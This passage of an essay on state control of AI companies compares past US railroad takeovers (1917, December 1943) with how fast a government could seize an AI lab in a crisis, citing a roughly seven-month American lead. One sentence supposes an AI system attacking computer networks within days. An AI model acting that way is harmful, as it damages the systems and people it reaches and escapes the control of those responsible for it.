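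Speed is the hardest difference to judge. The United States government took over the railroads more than eight months after entering the First World War. jhallard put the American laboratories' lead over their Chinese competitors at about seven months in early 2026, so an equally slow takeover could use up the whole lead. An AI system that attacked computer networks might do its damage within days. In a crisis that short, officials would probably use narrower orders, such as the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

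Governments can act faster when they have prepared. In December 1943 Roosevelt took over the railroads before a strike planned for December 30 could begin. He made their presidents colonels, kept them in charge and gave the railroads back after 19 days. A government that expected an AI crisis to last only days would need similar preparations. Those preparations would also make it easier to take over a company when there was no crisis.
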